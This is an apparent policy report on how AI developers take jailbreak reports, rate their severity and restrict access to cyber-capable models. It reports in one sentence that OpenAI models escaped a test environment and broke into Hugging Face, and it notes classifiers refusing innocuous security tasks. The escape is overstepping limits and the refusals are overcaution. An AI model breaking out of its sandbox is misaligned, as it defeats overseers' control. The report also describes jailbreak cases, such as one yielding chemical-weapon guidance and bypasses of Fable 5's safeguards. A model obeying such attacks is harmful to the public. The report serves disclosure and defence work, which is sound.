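| Anthropic's general disclosure policy | Websites, apps and other systems; takes jailbreaks by email | None promised | After written notice from Anthropic |
| Anthropic's bug bounty | Infrastructure and code, not jailbreaks | Yes | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; accepted applicants only | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
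| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5; open to anyone | No | Once the finder and Anthropic agree on timing |
| OpenAI's weapons bounty | The same kinds of weapons; accepted applicants only | Yes | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| OpenAI's security bounty | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | Yes | Allows publication |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Three of Google's four categories of prompt attack; content violations go elsewhere | Yes | Allows publication |

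Anthropic has several channels for reporting flaws in its models. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and the bug bounty terms it posted in May 2026 on HackerOne, a platform for flaw reports, give different email addresses for jailbreaks. Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 have their own HackerOne programme. The bounty terms require a working demonstration with every report, and Anthropic may close AI-written reports that prove false or merely theoretical. These rules protect its staff from submissions like those that swamped curl's volunteers.

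Payments for reports don't closely match the danger of the flaws. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that results only in a documentation warning, but it pays nothing for a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that people who find jailbreaks may be tempted to sell them on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

Google argues that jailbreaks don't suit a disclosure programme because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs people to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but gets no acknowledgement, and the form for illegal content comes with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither tool lets the user describe the jailbreak method, which Google would need to know to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also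 dispute that fixes require long-term work, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long fixes take, it would benefit from learning about the most dangerous jailbreaks early.

Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI gives an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

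Microsoft and Amazon are largely missing from this literature. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't assess their programmes, and Longpre and colleagues didn't survey either company's reporting forms or consult anyone who worked there. This gap is significant because both companies, like Google, sell access to other developers' models through their clouds. A customer who finds a flaw while using Claude on Microsoft's cloud may not know whether it lies in the model or in Microsoft's service. In its general policy, Anthropic excludes systems that a third party controls and tells researchers to follow that party's rules. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the user reached it, but most forms collect only the model's name.

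### Legal protection and the right to publish

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Anthropic promises this to anyone who follows its disclosure policy, but it alone decides who has done so. The policy invites people to email jailbreaks but also lists adversarial testing of models among its exclusions, so someone who tests Claude and reports a jailbreak can't be sure that the safe harbour applies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same problem across the industry, since probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules and the usual security programmes often exclude jailbreaks.

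Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But in the same clause it asks them not to tell the public or any third party about a flaw until it has given written notice. It sets no deadline for that notice, though it will soon give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw. Anthropic does promise to acknowledge a report within three business days, and it lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies.

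The weapons bounties go further and require a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". There is a good case for some of this secrecy. A prompt that extracts help with a biological weapon could do terrible harm, and it may still work occasionally after the developer has blocked it in most cases. But the agreements cover much more than the prompt. A finder who sees the same jailbreak work on a rival's model may not be allowed to warn the rival, and governments and the public may never learn that the jailbreak existed.

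Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could notify governments and other affected developers at any time. This would still protect potential victims while removing most of the secrecy that protects only the company's reputation.

They point to the cyber jailbreak programme as proof that Anthropic can manage without a non-disclosure agreement. In their view, Anthropic was more open about cyber than about weapons because the government had pressured it over Fable 5. That is plausible, but the difference in harm may also be part of the reason. Defenders can patch the software that a cyber jailbreak helps to attack, but they can't quickly protect a population from a pathogen.

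Developers may also have a legal motive to ignore reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company documenting its model's dangers creates evidence that could help someone sue it for negligence. If so, a safe harbour for researchers would solve only part of the problem, because developers' lawyers might still prefer not to receive reports.

### FLARE-AI: one report, several recipients

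Longpre and colleagues designed a reporting system, FLARE-AI, to address the practical problems of reporting flaws. They surveyed 12 existing systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Only two asked whether the flaw was already public, although the people who sort reports said this was critical to deciding what to handle first. Many AI researchers didn't know that the developers' channels existed.

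A FLARE-AI report starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the ordinary process stops and the reporter is directed to the proper authorities, because possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. The answers to the first two questions determine which questions come next. For example, a person reporting an accidental failure doesn't have to answer questions about attackers.

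Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to about 30. The fields include the system affected, the kind of flaw, its impact and how to reproduce it. The software then produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' computers can read.

The reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordination centres and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the affected model and delivers the report to their official email addresses or directly into their systems. By default it keeps no copy, so attackers have no central store of unfixed flaws to steal.

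The team consulted its 49 experts between June and August 2025. Those who find flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted a thorough one, so the system has a few required questions and many optional ones. Security researchers also used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the team made changes.

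These sessions are evidence that people can complete the form, but not that more people will report flaws or that developers will fix them sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. Most of the experts came from North America and Europe. Longpre and colleagues also expect large organisations to connect their systems more easily than small developers.

FLARE-AI saves reporters from writing the same report several times, but a developer that ignores emails can ignore these reports too. Wider distribution also increases the risk described by Schneier's "window of exposure", because every additional recipient of an unfixed jailbreak could leak it. The reporter chooses the recipients but may know little about how well each one keeps secrets.

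Developers could share reports among themselves instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to its *Publications*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

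Whoever receives a report has to decide how urgent it is. In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

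| Criterion | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | It does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
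| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with language models does an attack take? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The scores combine in three steps:

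1. The assessor scores capability gain from 0 to 4. A zero ends the process, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
2. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level.
3. The assessor may raise that level but never lower it.

Adding the scores lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another, so a narrow, difficult and secret technique can get a low total even if it reveals one devastating flaw in widely used software. Anthropic gives this as a reason to raise the level. Two other reasons are that the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, and that the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed ones.

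Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find this flaw. In December 2021, the capability gain would have been large and the rating severe, on Anthropic's assumption that no other tool could have found it. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak provides no capability gain and rates CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that turns off safeguards across many kinds of attack, which rates CJS-4.

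A jailbreak can therefore become less severe without any repair, because other tools gain the same abilities. This is reasonable, since attackers gain little from information they could get elsewhere. But somebody has to decide what attackers can already do. In the Amazon case, Anthropic made that comparison itself and found that weaker models could match Fable 5. If it had scored the capability gain as zero, the finding that led the government to restrict the model would have rated CJS-0.

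Because Anthropic's scale counts discoverability, a jailbreak scores lower while a trusted reporter keeps it secret. The severity score for Formreader's flaw, by contrast, would be the same however many people knew about it. Counting discoverability makes sense for measuring how quickly the developer must act, but it also lets a developer hold down its ratings by requiring finders to keep flaws secret.

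### Who should own the scale

Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, and says the US government has also given feedback. Anthropic has asked academics, civil society and everyone else to send comments by email. The partners therefore have a seat, in the terms used earlier, while the public is consulted. The draft doesn't specify who settles disagreements or commit Anthropic to publishing or answering the comments.

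There are good reasons for companies to write the first version. They see more jailbreaks than anyone else, and can test a technique on unreleased classifiers and older models within hours. They can also tie the ratings to action. Anthropic says it will begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the highest severity, and is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Speed mattered too, because in June neither the company nor the government had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. The partners also don't all share Anthropic's interests. Amazon's researchers, for example, reported the Fable 5 bypass. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are critical of self-grading, support the initiative and want other developers to join.

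The main objection is that a scale owned by the firms whose models it rates will lack credibility, as the newsletter Resilient Cyber argues. It favors moving the work to a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the newsletter's author is one of its founding members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies are also represented among the founders, so the companies would still have a say after the move but would lose final control.

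A rating may also influence whether a government intervenes, which gives a developer a strong reason to prefer a low one. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks and rate them. Its four criteria are how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working through long conversations and autonomous tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain it. These overlap heavily with Anthropic's criteria, so the two disagree mostly about who should do the rating. Government assessors would have less reason to protect a company's reputation, though they could have their own reasons to exaggerate or conceal a danger.

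Resilient Cyber also warns against expecting too much from any single number. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's servers, and Anthropic's criteria don't distinguish between them. The US government has stopped using software severity scores as the main basis for its agencies' repair deadlines, partly because those scores ignore whether anyone is exploiting a flaw.

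Rival scales could bring back the confusion that Anthropic's was meant to end. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, explains that this score measures how much prohibited material a model produces, on subjects from illicit drugs to chemical weapons. A jailbreak could score highly on 0DIN's scale and still be CJS-0 because the material is easy to find elsewhere. In November Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed another rating system. The criteria in the headline closely match Anthropic's first three. The Forum's involvement could bring in OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic did not name among its drafting partners, but the Forum's members are the companies whose models the system would rate.

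Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers who dispute a company's severity rating for a flaw in its model appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so. Outside firms already recheck Anthropic's severity ratings for flaws in other people's software, and the company has more reason to bias its ratings for jailbreaks of its own models.

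## How developers and cloud providers decide who gets access

Jailbreaks matter because developers give everyone access to models and rely on safeguards to block dangerous capabilities. Developers can also restrict access to users they choose, which is one of four ways to handle a model that can find and exploit software flaws.

| Kind of release | Who can use the riskier abilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
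| Full release | Anyone | A model whose files anyone can download |
| Release with safeguards | Nobody, if the safeguards work; everyone can use the rest of the model | Claude Fable 5 |
| Restricted access | Users the developer has approved | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | The Claude models that found the lattice attack, when Anthropic published it |

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It made Fable 5 available to everyone, with classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It lifted the cyber safeguards in Mythos 5 and limited access to selected defenders.

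Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the share is presumably much higher for people who work in security. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quoted an IBM researcher, Valentina Palmiotti, complaining that Fable refused even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". The classifiers also let some attacks through. About 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions about exploiting flaws within a few hours. After about two days it extended the technique to multi-step attacks, though it never completed a long one. Restricted access mainly addresses the refusals, by relaxing the safeguards for people who can show they are defenders.

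### Project Glasswing, April to December

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, so they could search their own software for flaws. The organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco, JPMorgan and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) said that account teams would contact customers who were on the access list. Priority went to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers whose software affects hundreds of millions of people.

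On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements before getting access to the model.

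Anthropic made that estimate itself and did not explain how. The criterion also favours suppliers over the organisations that depend on them, since a company that writes software for hospitals, unlike a single hospital, can plausibly reach 100 million people. Access also depended on geography. British companies had to wait until June, when BT became the first to join, according to Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing*.

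A week after the expansion, Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. AWS (2026) opened Fable 5 to customers generally but offered Mythos 5 only to those who already had Mythos Preview. A US government directive soon temporarily suspended both models.

In August Anthropic began to offer Mythos's results to people who could not use the model directly. It put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests patches, and announced plans to build the model into other firms' security products (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Anthropic reasoned that most of the danger comes from users who can steer the model, and that someone who receives only a list of flaws and suggested fixes can't ask for an exploit.

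In October Anthropic opened the Mythos models to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously loosened safeguards only on its Opus and Sonnet models. The programme has three tiers. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Glasswing members, which Anthropic picked in the spring, move into the top tier, Specialized Access, and need no new approval for current models. Other applicants for that tier face an in-depth review involving the US government. In November *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the release of a stronger Mythos model, which all three tiers now include.

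### The secrecy terms

Glasswing's first terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. If a large bank found a dangerous flaw in software that a hundred smaller banks also used, it could not warn them on its own initiative.

The partners had asked for this. Quartz reported that, according to Anthropic, the partners worried about exposing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them if their membership became known. Both worries were reasonable, because attackers could use a list of unpatched flaws or a list of the companies that hold one. But coordinated disclosure already addresses the first worry by delaying the release of details, while letting the finder warn the people who need to act.

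Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, argued in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. He encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to take the same approach. Other critics argued that Anthropic's restrictions put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, regulators had also been raising the issue privately because the programme excluded most bank supervisors. At the request of the Bank of England's governor, Anthropic was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on Mythos's findings.

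Anthropic changed Glasswing's terms in May 2026. Partners may now disclose their membership and share findings, tools, code and advice with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, maintainers, journalists and the public. They must still allow time for patches and withhold details that would help an attacker. Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before Gottheimer sent the letter, so the letter can't have been the only cause.

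The new terms allow partners to warn others but don't require them to. This matters to organisations like the community and regional banks that, Quartz reported, have been getting findings second-hand from larger banks. If a partner chooses not to share a finding, a smaller bank won't know it exists. The Next Web also noted that the change gave no one new access to the model, so 40 to 50 organisations would still see its results before everyone else.

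Partners influenced the original terms. The organisations left uninformed under those terms had more to lose, but they seem to have had no say until a congressman and some regulators took up their case.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

Anthropic first gave access to important organisations, whereas OpenAI began by checking people's identities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) offered users who verified their identity fewer refusals on security work, and offered invited teams still more permissive models.

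In April, a week or so after Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI preferred to grant access by objective criteria, such as identity checks, and wanted to automate them over time. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code.

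Large firms still got access early. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating companies. At least four of them (Cisco, JPMorgan, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) were also using Mythos.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each level of access allowed in May, using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When an ordinary user asks for a working exploit, GPT-5.5 declines and offers help with detecting the flaw. For a verified user, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but declines to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds that attack too and tries it on the test server. Such a request doesn't show whether the user owns the website, so OpenAI relies on its approval of the user and on monitoring.

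OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. In August, its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for those who test systems by attacking them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that a new model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but let only a limited group use its full cyber abilities. In November, OpenAI added a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, for a limited number of Red customers.

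The table sets OpenAI's terms from late November beside the latest terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Identity or business check; secure sign-in |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Evidence of past work, background checks, controlled devices |
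| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | The riskiest tests, on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | All of the Red Team security controls and more; review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Similar work to Defense Access, with fewer refusals on most older models | Identity check and hardware key for individuals; organisational review |
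| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks, writing exploits, GPT-5.6 Cyber, fewer refusals on the strongest general models | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Approved Red organisations | OpenAI's most capable cyber model | A further approval and required security setup |

Anthropic and OpenAI have partly swapped positions on individual access since April. An individual can now apply to Anthropic for a Mythos model with safeguards loosened for defensive work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. At OpenAI, an individual with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI's newest and strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Red. OpenAI does not take individual applications for Red, though it has made some exceptions.

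### Importance or identity

Selecting organisations by importance lets a small number of approvals protect many people. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits. The developer also has fewer users to monitor. But the developer has to know which software is important, and Formreader shows how that can fail. A small library may be used in thousands of products that no one has counted, and its maintainer would be unlikely to appear on a list of catastrophic targets. Independent researchers are also easy to miss, because they have no code base of their own.

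Formreader's maintainer can apply for access as an individual by going through identity checks. OpenAI requires an individual to be 18 or over, buy a paid plan, set up two secure sign-in methods, including a physical security key, and then pass an identity check. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical, government-issued identity document and a description of their security work, and may also ask for a live selfie.

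These requirements exclude people with no suitable document or no money for a subscription and a key. They also seriously hinder researchers who work under a pseudonym, as some do to avoid legal threats or government attention. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI does not list the checks behind a refusal or let its support staff overturn one. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who had been in the programme since April said that when OpenAI tightened its security rules, their work account couldn't use the required sign-in feature. Support suggested a personal account, which OpenAI refused after the user passed the identity check. This is one person's complaint, but OpenAI confirms that company-managed accounts can't use the feature and that its staff can't explain refusals.

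An identity check also reveals little about what someone intends. It excludes honest researchers in unsupported regions but can let through criminals with genuine passports. Both companies therefore monitor approved users and ask for more evidence before granting access to riskier capabilities.

Access to the higher tiers depends on reputation rather than identity. For Red Team Access, a security firm can show membership of a recognised body or credit for a recent CVE record. A small firm without either needs a year-old business registration, public information about its testing services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, so a talented new firm may have to wait. Approved firms can give Red Team Access to at most 75 people and Specialized Access to at most 25.

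Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which makes the applicant's importance a factor again. These factors may all be relevant, but they require much more judgement from the companies than an identity check does, and OpenAI's April principle was meant to limit that judgement.

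### What cloud providers do

Many organisations use Claude or GPT models through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. Amazon offers them through its Bedrock service, and Anthropic's Claude models are also available through Google and Microsoft. The provider runs the model, so the developer must share some of the decisions about who gets access.

AWS first hosted Mythos Preview in a single region, in Virginia, for customers on an allow-list. Under the present programme, a customer shows that it controls its cloud account by linking it to an Anthropic account and running a command that only an administrator can run. Anthropic then assesses the organisation and its work. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* says that Amazon's Bedrock service sets access criteria for each Claude model, so Anthropic's approval alone may not be enough.

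Keeping logs has proved harder. Anthropic requires all traffic on its Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days, including traffic on other companies' clouds, so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train models on this data and to record every time a person looks at it. But Anthropic's staff can't reach the Amazon Bedrock servers that run Claude, which appeals to customers with sensitive data. The Cyber Verification Program also normally requires people to review requests that automatic monitors have flagged, and Bedrock doesn't yet allow this. For now, only Bedrock customers that Anthropic already trusts enough to exempt from the storage rule can use the programme's loosened safeguards. Anthropic plans a system that would let eligible organisations store the data on cloud servers they control.

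Google's customers, by contrast, must accept an extra safety agreement and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access through other companies' platforms, where it can see less about who is using its models and why. Its late-November instructions for Amazon Bedrock list GPT-5.6 models for both Blue and Red, a generation older than the models it offers directly. A defender who has to stay on Amazon's cloud, perhaps because of rules about where data may go, can therefore have weaker tools than a competitor with the same approval.

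Approved users who deal directly with a developer can also have problems with how it uses their data. In late October OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that security professionals feared OpenAI would train competing products on their work. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, replied that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. A developer can hardly catch misuse without some monitoring, but defenders need to know what else it may do with their records.

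Either the developer or the cloud provider can cut off access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI can take smaller steps first. According to TechInformed's summary, its April action plan includes stricter blocking, lower usage limits, a new sign-in check and demotion to a lower tier. A cloud provider could also stop serving a model to a customer, since it runs the servers.

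### Who has the final say

According to their own documents, the developers decide on most applicants. OpenAI reviews requests before enabling access, and no contract or purchase guarantees approval. Anthropic decides who gets its two lower tiers of access, whether they apply directly or through a cloud provider. It reviews applications for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", but does not specify whether the government can veto an applicant, so the government's role could range from giving advice to making the decision.

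For Mythos Preview, the division of labour was less clear. AWS said it and Anthropic were taking a cautious approach together, and its account teams contacted the chosen customers, but it did not explain who had chosen them. An organisation that was not chosen would not have known which company to ask.

Once an organisation is approved, its administrator chooses which employees get access, within the tier's limits. An applicant whom Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days with better evidence. Neither company's terms provide for an appeal to anyone outside the company, so only the company that made a mistaken refusal can reverse it.

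Some companies have several interests in these decisions. Amazon, for example, hosts restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, uses Mythos as a Glasswing partner, and develops competing models. Its researchers also reported the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that led to the model's suspension, and Amazon is helping to draft the scale for rating such discoveries.

This overlap has advantages, because a cloud company has skilled testers and a strong reason to find weaknesses in what it sells. Amazon risked its own sales of Fable 5 by reporting the bypass, which makes a purely competitive motive less likely. But Amazon could also gain from a rival's troubles or from learning early what a rival's strongest model can do, and as a host it might prefer a lenient rating for a profitable model. Google is in a similar position as a host, partner and rival, and its researchers also look for flaws.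 Outsiders cannot check whether these companies keep their roles separate.

### The case for a head start

Anthropic and OpenAI both defend restriction as a way to give defenders a lead over attackers. The argument rests on five premises:

1. The model makes serious attacks much easier.
2. Attackers can't yet get the same ability elsewhere, but soon will.
3. The developer can keep the model from attackers in the meantime.
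4. The chosen defenders will use the time to find and fix flaws, and users will install the fixes.
5. The protection gained outweighs the harm to defenders who have to wait.

Good evidence supports the first premise. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases, according to Quartz. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. OpenAI's GPT-6 developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. These figures come from the companies selling the models, but the flaws are real enough for vendors to patch.

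The second premise holds only for a limited time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. In February OpenAI had predicted that many cyber-capable models would soon exist, including some that anyone could download. OpenAI reported Astra's abilities only three months after Anthropic's forecast. Critics can fairly ask what a delay of a few months achieves if rivals catch up so fast.

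That objection is weaker when the rival is also careful. OpenAI put safeguards on Astra and limited its riskiest uses, so attackers did not gain an equivalent model from its progress. Defenders lose their lead when attackers can get one through a leak, a lasting jailbreak or an unrestricted release. After that, withholding Mythos from a small defender would no longer deny attackers anything they lacked. The argument for a head start therefore supports a temporary restriction that the developer keeps reviewing, not a permanent one.

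The third premise is the least reliable when a programme grows. OpenAI admitted to a technical error in its identity checks and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, but did not say whether anyone unsuitable had got in. Vetting users also does not control what a model does during the developer's own tests. Last summer OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI code.

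Defenders have used their time to find flaws, and Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity in less than two months. But Anthropic counted flaws found rather than fixed, and in its separate open-source work, patches have lagged far behind reports. Software owners with more capacity have a better record. Johnson reported that owners had patched all the flaws from OpenAI's November demonstration, including those in Linux and 81 in Firefox.

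Patches reveal the flaws they fix, so a burst of them from well-equipped partners could briefly increase the danger to organisations that update slowly. Giving those partners a head start would still be worthwhile if attackers were about to find most of the flaws anyway, but nobody knows what share they would have found.

The fifth premise depends on what small defenders need. When a partner repairs widely used software, the clinic benefits without having access itself, but this does not help if the weakness is in an obscure library, in code written only for the clinic, or in how someone set up its server. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos in June, at most about one in a thousand of that estimate. The organisations that waited were often those with the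 fewest staff to respond when attackers caught up.

Giving the clinic a login would not help much, since it has nobody to run such a model. OpenAI's action plan proposes to reach hospitals, schools, water utilities and local governments through the firms that manage their security. In June, OpenAI started a partner programme that lets security vendors use its models in their products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic allows approved firms to do security work for customers with Mythos, provided the customers receive only finished results and never prompt the model.

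This is probably the quickest route to the clinic, but it concentrates risk in the supplier. A firm that manages security for hundreds of clinics already has access to all their systems, and an attacker who broke into the firm would get a strong model as well. Such firms rely on remote-management tools, and abuse of these tools made up 26% of detections in a report by the security company Guardz, cited by TechInformed. The clinic would also depend on its supplier's judgement about which findings to act on first, and would still have to pay for the service. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security consists of credits for using Claude, which could help Formreader's maintainer but not the clinic.

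OpenAI has used much the same premises to argue for wider access. It argues that if defenders have little time to prepare, excluding most of them wastes that time. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how many people they could admit without also admitting attackers, and Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's position by accepting individual applications. Anthropic originally said it would not release Mythos-level abilities more widely until safeguards were strong enough, and it judges for itself when they are.

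## Governments as recipients and coordinators of vulnerability reports

Developers' programmes leave a gap that no single company can close. Several firms may be searching Formreader at the same time without knowing about each other, and none of them has a list of everyone who runs it. To address this, the US government set up a clearinghouse in 2026 that collects vulnerability reports, removes duplicates, ranks the reports and passes them to those who can fix the problems. Elsewhere, lawmakers have made certain reports compulsory.

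### Section 2(d) and Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. Its tasks are to coordinate scanning so that participants don't all search the same code, to find and confirm flaws, and to organise repairs and the distribution of patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The order provides no new funding and gives nobody a right to sue if a warning never reaches them.

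The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon.

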